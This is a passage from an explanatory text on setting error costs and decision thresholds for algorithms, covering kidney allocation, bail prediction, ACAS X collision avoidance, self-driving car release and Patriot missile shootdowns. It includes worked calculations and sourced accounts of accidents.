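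The cost formula fills this gap by assuming, in effect, that taking a hard-to-place kidney out of sequence always saves it, at a cost of 0, and that leaving it in sequence always wastes it, at a cost of 1. In the records, centres eventually discarded 58 percent of the kidneys that were still unplaced after 100 offers. If a discarded kidney costs 1, a needless bypass still costs 0.5, and leaving the sequence cuts the chance of discard from 58 to 29 percent, then each correct intervention lowers the expected cost by 0.29 instead of 1. The threshold falls from 67 percent to 0.29/(0.29 + 0.5), or 37 percent, so kidneys with a 40 to 65 percent chance of early acceptance would stay in sequence.

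Pollack and colleagues estimate that their rules could have flagged about 3,700 of the 8,418 kidneys that went unused in 2023. Those kidneys might have had a second chance at being transplanted, but the number of extra transplants depends on the missing results.

The best-known attempt to deal with missing outcomes concerns bail, where nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on released defendants in New York City and compared it with the judges. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the general problem of missing outcomes.

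Their solution relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, and on some judges being more lenient than others. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 defendants in 100, of whom 14 fail to return, while a strict judge releases 80 in 100, of whom 11 fail to return. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 and jails the 10 with the highest predicted risk. If 6 of those 10 failed to return, the algorithm has released 80 people with 8 failures, compared with the strict judge's 11. Every outcome is on record because the algorithm jails only people whom the lenient judge released.

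The method can't test the release of a defendant whom the lenient judge jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated those outcomes from released defendants with similar recorded data, and checked how the results changed if the jailed defendants were in fact riskier. In their main simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the number jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to return to court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

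Judges may see things that aren't in the records, such as a defendant's manner or family in the courtroom. Comparing lenient and strict judges doesn't fully solve this problem, because the algorithm's jailings include the 10 chosen by the lenient judge. If that judge spotted three dangerous people in court whom the algorithm would have released, the algorithm working alone could have had about 11 failures, the same as the strict judge.

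The comparison is also less informative if judges differ in skill as well as leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives an invented example about findings of negligence. One judge finds 59 percent of people liable, including 20 of the 400 who had been careful. Another finds 51 percent liable, including 180 of the careful people. The first judge looks stricter but is more accurate, so a researcher who attributes the difference to strictness will draw the wrong conclusions. In the bail example, comparing the algorithm with a strict judge who has poor judgment would make it look better than comparing it with a typical judge.

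Judges may also have other aims. They might release someone likely to miss a court date who is the only carer for a child, or detain someone certain to return who may threaten a witness. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that this could make an algorithm look better than it is, but they report that their simulated gains extend to every category of crime they examined, including violent crime. Arrest records are an imperfect check, though. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites research showing that arrests differ systematically from actual offending, so an algorithm that predicts arrests well may partly be predicting where the police look.

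*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses agreement among experts to fill in missing outcomes. If nearly all judges would jail a certain kind of defendant, that agreement can substitute for the outcome nobody saw. This is sensible where the experts have good reasons, which the operators at Belle did not. The worst-case method from Dane County makes no such assumption, which is partly why it could safely change so little.

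An experiment would supply the missing outcomes directly. A court can't easily release dangerous people at random, but a procurement organization could randomly choose the route for kidneys close to the threshold. The two routes have nearly the same expected cost there, so choosing at random would add little to it.

### Who sets the cost ratio

Gaus and colleagues leave setting the costs to whoever deploys the robot. Pollack and colleagues suggest that studies of clinicians and procurement staff could help set β, and use 0.5 until then. Raghu and colleagues avoid choosing a ratio by having the algorithm refer as many patients as the doctors' majority votes did. This keeps whatever balance the doctors had struck between misses and needless referrals.

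Past decisions can also reveal the ratio of error costs. Suppose a judge jails defendants whose risk of failing to return is above 25 percent and releases the others. At 25 percent the two errors have equal expected costs, so the judge treats a failure to return as (1 − 0.25)/0.25, or three, times as bad as jailing somebody who would have come back. The calculation requires the borderline defendant's risk. The average risk among jailed defendants is higher, and if it were 45 percent, using it would give a ratio of only 1.2.

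It also assumes that the judge knows the risks. A judge who thinks the borderline defendant has a 40 percent risk, when the true risk is 25 percent, is applying a ratio of 1.5 but will appear to be applying 3. Some judges also have no stable ratio. In a review, Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, notes that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones, and that the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. Jailing someone at a 20 percent risk implies a ratio of at least 4, and releasing someone at 40 percent implies at most 1.5. Unless the judge had other reasons, at least one of those decisions was a mistake, and a ratio that software learned from both would reflect that mistake.

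The kidney records give a rough check on the chosen β. At 0.5, the software would take about 37 percent of the test kidneys out of sequence, and three in ten of those would have been accepted early anyway. In the records that Pollack and colleagues started from, about 10 percent of kidneys came from donors with any sign of a placement out of sequence. Procurement organizations may have considered bypassing patients much worse than β = 0.5 implies, been unable to tell which kidneys were at risk, or been held back by rules and habit. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right. But a hospital system that adopted 0.5 would change policy substantially, and the patients it bypassed would have a fair claim to be consulted. Research that Pollack and colleagues cite has found socioeconomic differences among the people who receive kidneys out of sequence.

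Few people can say what β should be, but they may be able to say how many of 100 kidneys like this one would have to be accepted early before it was wrong to skip the queue. An answer of 67 means a β of about 0.5. If committee members' answers ranged from 50 to 80, β would range from 1 down to 0.25. The software could then decide for the groups at the top and bottom of the earlier table, whose route is the same throughout that range, and people could decide for the two middle groups until the committee agreed.

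## Simulation studies: aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars

Engineers who design collision alarms for aircraft can run their software through a million simulated encounters, change one error cost and run it again. They see the effect much sooner than a hospital system that set β at 0.5, which would take years to learn how that value affected patients. The engineers have little alternative to simulation, because real collisions are too rare to learn from. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate for jet airliners at one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours.

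TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large airliners must carry, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, projects both flight paths in straight lines and checks whether they pass too close. If they might, it issues a traffic advisory, which tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb, descend or level off. Engineers wrote its rules by hand over decades, and the rules are now so entangled that a recent revision with only a few changes took nearly six years. They also produce many false alarms. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance*, report that more than 80 percent of TCAS alerts in the United States occur during normal operations. About half come from aircraft that are passing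 500 feet above or below each other, as the rules of the air allow.

Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began work on a successor called ACAS X for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2009. Its engineers assign a penalty to each kind of event, and a computer uses those penalties to find the rules. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard on September 20, 2018.

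### From a list of costs to an instruction

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, gave an early prototype these costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near collision (within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally) | 1 |
| Alert | 0.01 |
| Reversed instruction, such as "climb" after "descend" | 0.01 |
| Strengthened instruction | 0.009 |
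| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

They say they chose the values "somewhat arbitrarily", apart from giving an alert a small penalty compared with a near collision. The certified system has its own values, but they follow the same pattern. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction.

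If nothing else mattered, an alert at these costs would be worth giving only when it lowered the chance of a near collision by more than 1 percentage point. But the system decides again every second, so the computer works backwards from the moment when the two aircraft are closest, a method called dynamic programming. At that moment the cost is 1 if they are within 100 feet vertically and 0 otherwise. For each possible situation one second earlier, the computer adds the cost of each available instruction to the probability-weighted average cost of the situations it could lead to, and keeps the instruction with the lowest total. It repeats this for each earlier second, back to 40 seconds before the closest point. A situation consists of the height difference, both vertical speeds, the time left and the instruction already in force. The prototype has 8.7 million situations, and one processor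 can fill in the table of best instructions in under a minute. In flight, the system looks up the instruction in this table.

In one simulated encounter, the table gave an expected cost of 0.012 for "descend", 0.013 for no alert and 0.020 for "climb", so the pilots heard "descend". Most of the 0.012 is the cost of the alert itself. The expected cost of no alert is almost as low because the system can still alert a second later.

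When the intruder is at nearly the same height, the optimized system often delays its alert, which surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. The option to wait explains the delay: it is not yet clear which aircraft will end up higher, and an early alert may need reversing. In the simplest version, the system also gives no alert in the last five seconds before a collision. That version assumes that pilots always take five seconds to respond, so whatever cost it assigns to a near collision, an alert that late would add 0.01 to the total and prevent nothing. If the model allows some pilots to respond faster, alerts in the last seconds become worth giving.

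### How much of the advantage survives harder tests

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos first tested the prototype on a million head-on encounters, drawn from the same model of aircraft movement that the computer had used to find the policy. It allowed 3 near collisions, against 169 for TCAS, and alerted in 69 percent of encounters, against 99 percent. They then switched to a more realistic model built from nine months of American radar data:

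| System | Cost of an alert | Near collisions per 100,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | none set | 1,130 | 92.9% |
| Prototype | 0.01 | 88 | 93.2% |
| Robust prototype | 0.01 | 30 | 96.3% |
| Robust prototype | 0.10 | 290 | 83.1% |

The alert rates are high because nearly all these encounters are dangerous. At every step, the robust version scores each instruction by its worst result under three assumptions about how erratically aircraft fly. This applies Wald's rule to models, and here it cut near collisions by about two-thirds with a few more alerts.

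The bottom two rows show that making the penalty for an alert ten times as large avoided about 13,200 alerts per 100,000 encounters but allowed about 260 more near collisions, or one for every 51 alerts avoided. The engineers had treated a near collision as equal to 100 alerts in one row and 10 in the other, so one would expect a rate between those figures. The simulation can't show whether avoiding 51 alerts is worth one more near collision.

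TCAS allowed about 56 times as many near collisions as the prototype in the first test and 13 times as many in the second. By 2013, when Holland and colleagues had a version ready for flight tests, the ratio had fallen to 2.4, partly because the tests had become more realistic by including sensor errors, and partly because the later version had to meet other aims as well.

The absolute figures also depend on the tests. Engineers measure safety by the risk ratio, the number of near collisions with a system as a share of the number without it. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports a ratio of 9.0 percent for TCAS, but the ratio was 3.6 percent in tests a year later. The comparison with ACAS X varied less, since the newer system had roughly half the risk of TCAS in both sets of tests.

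### Costs as settings

The cost of an alert is 0.01 in one chapter of the 2011 report and 0.001 in another. Nobody at Lincoln Laboratory measured what an alert costs an airline, a pilot or a controller. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos recommend choosing the value by its results. Engineers try values across the range from 0 to 1, plot safety against the alert rate, and pick the value that gives the fewest alerts at the required level of safety. A regulator may be able to set that level without knowing the cost of a false alarm.

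Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of this work over fifteen months. After each round, they tested the new version on millions of simulated encounters and on recordings of more than 100,000 real ones in which TCAS had alerted. Specialists then listed what they disliked, and the engineers changed the costs.

The first version was safe, but it reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. It also told pilots to cross the other aircraft's altitude 54 percent more often. Pilots dislike these crossings because they can mean climbing towards an aircraft above them. The engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further one infinite. They also added a penalty that grew the more an instruction differed from what the pilots were already doing.

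| Measure, compared with TCAS | Change in the final version |
|---|---|
| Risk of a near collision | −59% |
| Alerts | −59% |
| Alerts that require a climb or descent | −28% |
| Reversals | −65% |
| Altitude crossings | −53% |
| Strengthened instructions | +6% |

(The text of the same paper gives 50 percent for alerts and 68 percent for reversals.) ACAS X strengthens its instructions more often because the new costs lead it to start with the mildest instruction that seems safe. TCAS often starts with a strong instruction and weakens it later.

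The team's stated rule was that ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. This rule protects the existing system, as in the Dane County study, but the last row shows that the team made an exception. The team also gave more attention to near collisions that the system causes than to those it fails to prevent, although the formula gives both a penalty of 1. ACAS X halved the first kind and cut the second by about two-thirds.

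Tuning works only for situations that have been simulated. The 2012 version issued 38 percent more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because its model didn't include such approaches. The laboratory then added a separate table for that procedure, which pilots apply to one chosen aircraft while the general table covers other aircraft.

### Überlingen: one crew obeyed the machine

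On July 1, 2002, two aircraft with TCAS were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, because a controller had told them to. The second crew followed TCAS and also descended, and the aircraft collided.

Comparing the accuracy of TCAS with that of controllers would not have prevented this collision, which happened because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. If both had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended, and if both had ignored it, one would have descended while the other presumably held its height. When two decisions have to fit together, dividing authority between a person and a machine can be worse than giving all of it to either, even if both are usually right. For that reason, the random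 split that limits a plant's regret over its alarms would be a terrible way to decide who obeys TCAS.

In the United States, pilots must now follow a resolution advisory from the collision avoidance system at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Slides by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), which investigates American air accidents, summarize this FAA guidance.

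TCAS could also have saved the aircraft by reversing the second crew's instruction to a climb, but its rules did not allow that reversal. It is tempting to conclude that a high cost on reversals is dangerous. But a rough calculation suggests that the cost matters much less than whether the machine considers disobedience at all. Let *q* be the probability that the other aircraft is descending when it should be climbing. Assume that two aircraft moving in the same direction have a 50 percent chance of a near collision, and that two moving in opposite directions have none. If the second crew keeps descending, the expected cost is 0.5*q*. If the machine reverses the instruction at a cost of *c*, the expected cost is 0.5(1 − *q*) + *c*. Reversing is cheaper when

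*q* > 0.5 + *c*

With the prototype's penalty of 0.01 for reversing, the machine should reverse once the probability that the other crew is disobeying reaches 51 percent. With ten times that penalty, it should wait until the probability reaches 60 percent, which would take little longer if the other aircraft was visibly descending. A machine programmed to assume obedience sets *q* to zero and never reverses, whatever the penalty. An infinite penalty also prevents reversals, and ACAS X applies one to second reversals. This prevents a repeat of the ten reversals in 21 seconds, but leaves no remedy if a crew disobeys at first and then changes its mind.

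TCAS later received a fix for this particular situation. The designers of ACAS X tried to deal with the general problem by modelling pilots as unreliable. In one version, the pilot has a one-in-six chance of starting to respond in each second after the alert. In another, a pilot who hears a reversal has a one-in-four chance per second of switching to the new instruction. The computer then reverses its instructions in more situations, to leave time for a slow response. This calculation accounts for human error in carrying out the machine's decision, which the deferral rule leaves out.

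### Washington: the silence below 900 feet

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (NTSB, 2026) attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the helicopter was above its permitted altitude, its crew believed they could see the jet, and a blocked transmission had cut off part of an instruction to pass behind it. The alarm was therefore only one of several defences that failed.

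The jet's TCAS gave its pilots a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but no resolution advisory (an instruction to climb or descend). According to the NTSB's slides on aircraft systems (2026), TCAS worked as designed. It issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing.

The full report, NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), explains in a footnote where the limits came from. Early versions of TCAS could not distinguish airborne aircraft from those waiting to take off, so arriving pilots got instructions to avoid aircraft on the ground. Designers therefore turned off the instructions near the ground. Newer transponders transmit whether an aircraft is airborne, which can reduce these false alarms, but nobody ever adjusted the limits.

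In terms of the cost table, the limit gives any instruction below 900 feet an infinite cost, so no probability of a collision is high enough to justify one. With a finite cost, the improvement in transponders would have prompted someone to redo the calculation. If 999 of 1,000 low-altitude warnings come from parked aircraft and one from a real threat, the probability that a warning is real is 0.1 percent. That is well below the 1 percent needed to justify an alert with a cost of 0.01, so the system should stay silent. If the new transponders remove 990 of the false warnings, the probability rises to 10 percent and the system should alert, even though the costs are the same.

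An instruction to descend near the ground could fly an aircraft into it. That is a good reason to penalize "descend" heavily at low altitude, as Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos suggest, but it doesn't apply to "climb". The harm from a false "climb" is not trivial either, because it disrupts a landing and may send the jet towards other traffic. Someone would have to estimate that harm, which a flat prohibition makes unnecessary.

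Below 900 feet, TCAS in effect leaves collision avoidance to the pilots. They still get a traffic advisory, but FAA guidance forbids them to manoeuvre on that alone. The crew therefore had to find a helicopter in the dark before they could act on the warning, and they had about 20 seconds to do it.

According to AVweb, investigators think ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, and ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, could have significantly reduced the risk of this collision, but neither aircraft could have carried its version. A year after the accident, the NTSB's report still listed no ACAS Xa hardware for this type of jet, and the ACAS Xr standard was a draft. Regulators were considering a cut-off of 100 or 200 feet, below which the helicopter version would give no alerts. That choice may matter as much as the optimized table, which can't help below the cut-off.

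### The cost of waiting

Waiting for a better machine also does harm. For ACAS X the average harm is small, because TCAS already prevents most collisions. With one collision per 100 million flight hours, the new system would prevent about six per billion hours if the 59 percent reduction in simulated near collisions carried over to real collisions. Going without any collision avoidance system did more harm. The NTSB called for one in 1969, and the FAA issued its rule requiring TCAS in January 1989. In between, collisions over San Diego and Cerritos, California, killed 226 people. Not all of those deaths count as regret, since engineers needed some of those twenty years to make the equipment work.

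The amounts are much larger for cars, because human drivers kill so many people. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research organization, asked how safe self-driving cars should be before anyone can buy one. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves 2017) compares three rules, which release the cars when they are 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver.

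Their answer depends on how fast people buy the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much more people drive as a result and how safe ordinary cars become. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool that lets readers change these assumptions, calls such factors "deeply uncertain". Kalra and Groves therefore ran their model through 500 futures instead of forecasting one. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), early release saved more lives in the short term in most of these futures, and in the long term in all of them.

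Exceptions are possible in the short term. For example, if cars that are 10 percent safer per mile lead people to travel 12 percent further, deaths rise by 0.8 percent (0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008).

RAND's article illustrates the long term with a pair of scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | nearly perfect |
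| Years until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1,100,000 | 580,000 |

The article doesn't use the word "regret", but regret is easy to calculate from its numbers. In this future, early release has no regret and late release has a regret of 520,000 lives. If early release saves more lives in all 500 futures, its long-term regret is zero in every one, and the decision needs neither probabilities nor minimax regret. That would be about as strong a result as a simulation can give, but it would apply only to the futures included in the model.

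### Cars that don't improve

The cars in the early scenario are about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035, largely because they learn from the miles they drive. A much simpler model than RAND's shows how much this improvement matters. It assumes that deaths without self-driving cars stay at 37,000 a year, that the cars' share of miles rises linearly to 80 percent, and that their safety improves linearly until 2035 and then stays level. By 2070, early release saves about 777,000 lives and late release about 400,000. Both figures are lower than in RAND's scenario, where people travel more each year, but the ratio between them is almost the same.

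| Safety of the early cars from 2035 on | Lives saved by early release | Lives saved by late release |
|---|---|---|
| 90% safer than human drivers | 777,000 | 400,000 |
| 46% safer | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 10% safer (no improvement) | 89,000 | 400,000 |

In every row, the late cars are 90 percent safer than human drivers, assuming developers can reach that level by 2040 with test fleets. If the early cars never improved and stayed on the road permanently, releasing them would lead to about 311,000 more deaths than waiting. Early release is the better choice if the early cars become at least 46 percent safer than human drivers, which is well below the improvement RAND assumes. The bottom row is also too pessimistic, because a country that released mediocre cars in 2020 could still replace them with excellent ones in 2040.

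In the simple model, whether waiting for nearly perfect cars saves more lives than early release depends on the length of the wait. Buyers take up nearly perfect cars in 30 years instead of 40. If such cars were available after six more years of testing, waiting would save about as many lives as early release. If buyers took them up no faster, the break-even wait would be less than a year.

### A backlash

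Kalra herself raises the other main objection, that a crash caused by a fairly safe self-driving car could provoke a backlash that halts the industry. She says this could lead to the greatest loss of life of all. She thinks the right time to introduce these cars is probably when their safety is between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

Suppose a backlash after early release keeps the cars off the road for decades, so that they save only 200,000 lives by 2070, while a late release avoids the backlash. With RAND's figures for the other outcomes, the regrets in lives are:

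| Regret | No backlash | Backlash after early release |
|---|---|---|
| Early release | 0 | 380,000 |
| Late release | 520,000 | 0 |

Early release is still the better choice under minimax regret, and also under expected cost unless the chance of a backlash is above 58 percent. If the backlash were so severe that early release saved nobody, the largest regret of early release would rise to 580,000, waiting would be the better choice under minimax regret, and the break-even probability for expected cost would fall to 47 percent. The case for early release therefore holds if the risk of a backlash is moderate, but not if a backlash is likely. With this one future added to the 500, early release is also no longer the better choice in every future.

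A backlash against self-driving cars can be rational. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths, and cars that are 10 percent safer would cause 90. If half of those 90 come from mistakes that a human driver would not have made, the cars save 55 people and kill 45 others. Anyone who gives a death caused more than 1.22 times (55/45) the weight of a death allowed should oppose the change. The 45 people killed also have names and grieving families, while nobody can identify the 55 saved. If the cars were 90 percent safer, with the same split, they would save 95 people and kill 5 others, and the ratio would have to exceed 19.

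RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. It says that neither he nor those companies influenced the research, which RAND funded from gifts and its own income and put through peer review. Companies like Nuro would gain from early release, so the tie is relevant mainly to the choice of assumptions, such as how fast the cars improve. Readers can check the central result themselves, because a few lines of arithmetic reproduce it from the stated assumptions.

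### What a driverless fleet can prove about deaths

A rule that allows self-driving cars to be sold once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers requires a way to establish that they are, and Kalra points out that there was no accepted method. For deaths, the difficulty is mostly statistical. Americans drive a little over 3 trillion miles a year, so 37,000 deaths amount to about 1.2 per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives 50 million miles without a death, that is very weak evidence that its cars are safer, because human drivers would be expected to cause only 0.6 deaths over that distance, and more than half the time would cause none.

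The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. The result depends partly on luck, so the last column gives the chance that a fleet of that quality would succeed.

| True safety of the fleet | Miles needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% safer | 250 million | 74% |
| 75% safer | 400 million | 67% |
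| 10% safer | 23 billion | 50% |

A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover 250 million miles in five years and 23 billion in about 450, so proving that a car is nearly perfect takes far less driving than proving that it is slightly better than a person. In RAND's model, the rule that saves the most lives is also the one that no test fleet could satisfy with evidence on deaths. A regulator who insisted on such evidence would in effect be choosing late release.

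Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. If crashes with injuries are 60 times as common as deaths, the test needs fewer than 400 million miles instead of 23 billion. But a lower injury rate implies a lower death rate only if the cars avoid severe crashes as well as they avoid mild ones. A car that never runs into the vehicle ahead but sometimes fails to see a pedestrian at night could cause fewer injuries and more deaths than human drivers do. The comparison also has to use human drivers on the same roads and in the same weather. A fleet that keeps to city streets in good weather would look safer than the national average even if it drove no better than the people around it. If people leave their own minor crashes unreported while the fleet reports every one, the fleet would look worse than it is.

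Simulation helps less with self-driving cars than it did with ACAS X. Lincoln Laboratory could describe an encounter between two aircraft with a few numbers and check its model against months of radar data. A street is harder to model because it contains cyclists, children and roadworks, and the most important crashes may be the ones nobody thought to simulate. A smaller oversight of this kind occurred with parallel runways.

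A regulator can limit the risk by releasing the cars in stages. Ten thousand cars driving 50,000 miles each would cover 500 million miles a year. Human drivers would cause about 6 deaths over that distance, and cars that were 50 percent more dangerous would cause about 9. After four years, the more dangerous cars would have caused around 36 deaths instead of 24. The mistake would have killed 12 people, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. If the cars were safe, the same four years would have produced 2 billion miles of experience to learn from.

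## Investigations of air-defence shootdowns

In air defence, a false positive means firing at a friendly or civilian aircraft, and a miss means letting a real attack through. Crews can't rerun a real encounter as they could a simulated one, and the public usually learns how a crew and its software divided the decision only if they shot at the wrong aircraft.

The best-known cases involve Patriot, a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the 2003 invasion of Iraq: nine successful ones against ballistic missiles and two that destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three people. Hawley, a psychologist at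 the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the laboratory's study of what had gone wrong.

### Three mistakes in two weeks

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado fighter-bomber. The software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, so the crew saw what looked like an attack on a radar site, possibly their own. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) quotes a British inquiry that put their decision time at about one minute. A coded radio exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF) should have shown that the aircraft was friendly, but Patriot's IFF equipment performed poorly in that war. The crew broke no rule, because the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence at what the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, as *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) points out.

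A requirement for human approval might not have saved the Tornado. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified track. This seems to describe the Tornado, because Patriot shot down only one other friendly aircraft and was in automatic mode when it did.

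Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. Neither Ding nor Kahn and colleagues report how Patriot had classified the F-16, how long the pilot had to decide or which rule of engagement applied. Because the battery never fired, a list of its engagements would show no error, even though its false lock helped to cause the incident. Pilots feared flying near Patriot because its radars locked on to them so often. These repeated false locks may have made the pilot quicker to shoot, whereas repeated false alarms at Belle led operators to ignore a real one.

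After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. About a week after the F-16 incident, the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Patriot radars close together can produce such "ghost tracks" by interfering with each other when they follow the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready.

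The director meant only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the missile switched on its seeker, which found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be there. The pilot died. Hawley doesn't say how long the director had to decide, though ballistic missiles generally leave very little time.

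The standby procedure was supposed to give people the decision, but it left the batteries' default unchanged. One person controlled the launchers and others controlled the mode. An order that meant "prepare" in semi-automatic mode meant "fire" in automatic mode, and the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot.

In 2007, Hawley wrote that the software had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In his 2017 account, interference had produced a missile track with no object behind it, which implies a different remedy. Software that distinguishes aircraft from missiles more reliably would have helped the Tornado, but it would not necessarily remove such a track.

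### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. It compared nine ballistic-missile attacks with 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, or about 4,600 flights for each attack. This table uses illustrative rather than measured rates of misreading and assumes that Patriot detects every real missile.

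| Friendly flights misread as missiles | False missiles | Real missiles | Chance that a reported missile is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 4,600 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |

In the bottom row, the software classifies 99.9 percent of friendly flights correctly, but more than four in five of its missile reports are still false.

Whether a crew should fire also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error in Patriot's software prevented it from intercepting a Scud, an Iraqi ballistic missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Suppose one missile in ten would do that much harm and the others none, so that each missile let through kills 2.8 people on average. Suppose also that every shot hits and that shooting down a friendly aircraft kills its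 crew of two. Never firing would then lead to about 25 deaths. Firing at every reported missile would lead to about 8 deaths if the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, and 82 if it mistook one in 1,000. The two policies would lead to the same number of deaths at an error rate of about one in 3,250.

A crew that can check a report may do better than either policy. If a check correctly ruled out nine in ten false missiles but wrongly ruled out one in twenty real ones, the toll at one in 1,000 would fall from 82 to about 9. This benefit disappears if the crew has no time to check or nothing to check against.

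The table assumes that every false missile report comes from a misread aircraft, which does not quite describe either shootdown. The number of ghost tracks depends on how close together the radars are, as well as on how many aircraft fly past. Nine is the wrong base rate for the Tornado, because the software had reported an anti-radiation missile and none of the successful engagements was against a missile of that type. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, every report of one was false, and crews should have believed none of them, however accurate the software was in general.

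### Why the crews believed the software

Hawley traces the problem to the automatic mode's firing logic, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft could get in the way there, and a single miss could destroy a city, so firing on weak evidence made sense. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace. In signal detection terms, the Army moved a detector to a place with a different base rate and different error costs without properly resetting its criterion.

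The Army knew some of this, and when it introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 war, however, crews needed that mode against Scuds, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. Crews reported close calls with friendly aircraft but shot none down, and the Army came away confident. It then staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers and trained them less. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the training courses did not include this information. The courses were largely rote drills, and crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

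Experiments have found automation bias in people who had only been given a computer aid, whereas the Army had taught this bias to its crews. Such weapons had to be under "positive human control", a requirement similar to the current US directive on autonomous weapons, but this gave little protection. According to Hawley, people claimed to meet the requirement when they had little more than somebody sitting at the console.

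Hawley wants longer training with difficult cases, so that crews learn when to doubt the system. But he is no longer sure what adequate training would be, because people are bad at watching for hours for a rare failure. The Army has since added cases like those of 2003 to its courses and shown trainees how to question a classification. Crews still made the same kinds of mistakes when tests of later software presented them with situations they had not trained for. Distrust is also dangerous, because operators who checked every track in a mass missile attack would be overwhelmed.

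Hawley had described these risks in an unpublished paper in 1992, so his explanation is more than hindsight. He says that his field is good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make, but very weak at predicting when and how often they will make them. A commander choosing between the two modes needs to know how often errors will happen. From a 1992 warning that crews would one day shoot down a friendly aircraft, the Army could not have learned whether this would happen once in ten engagements or once in ten thousand.

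### Patriot, Aegis and the Vincennes

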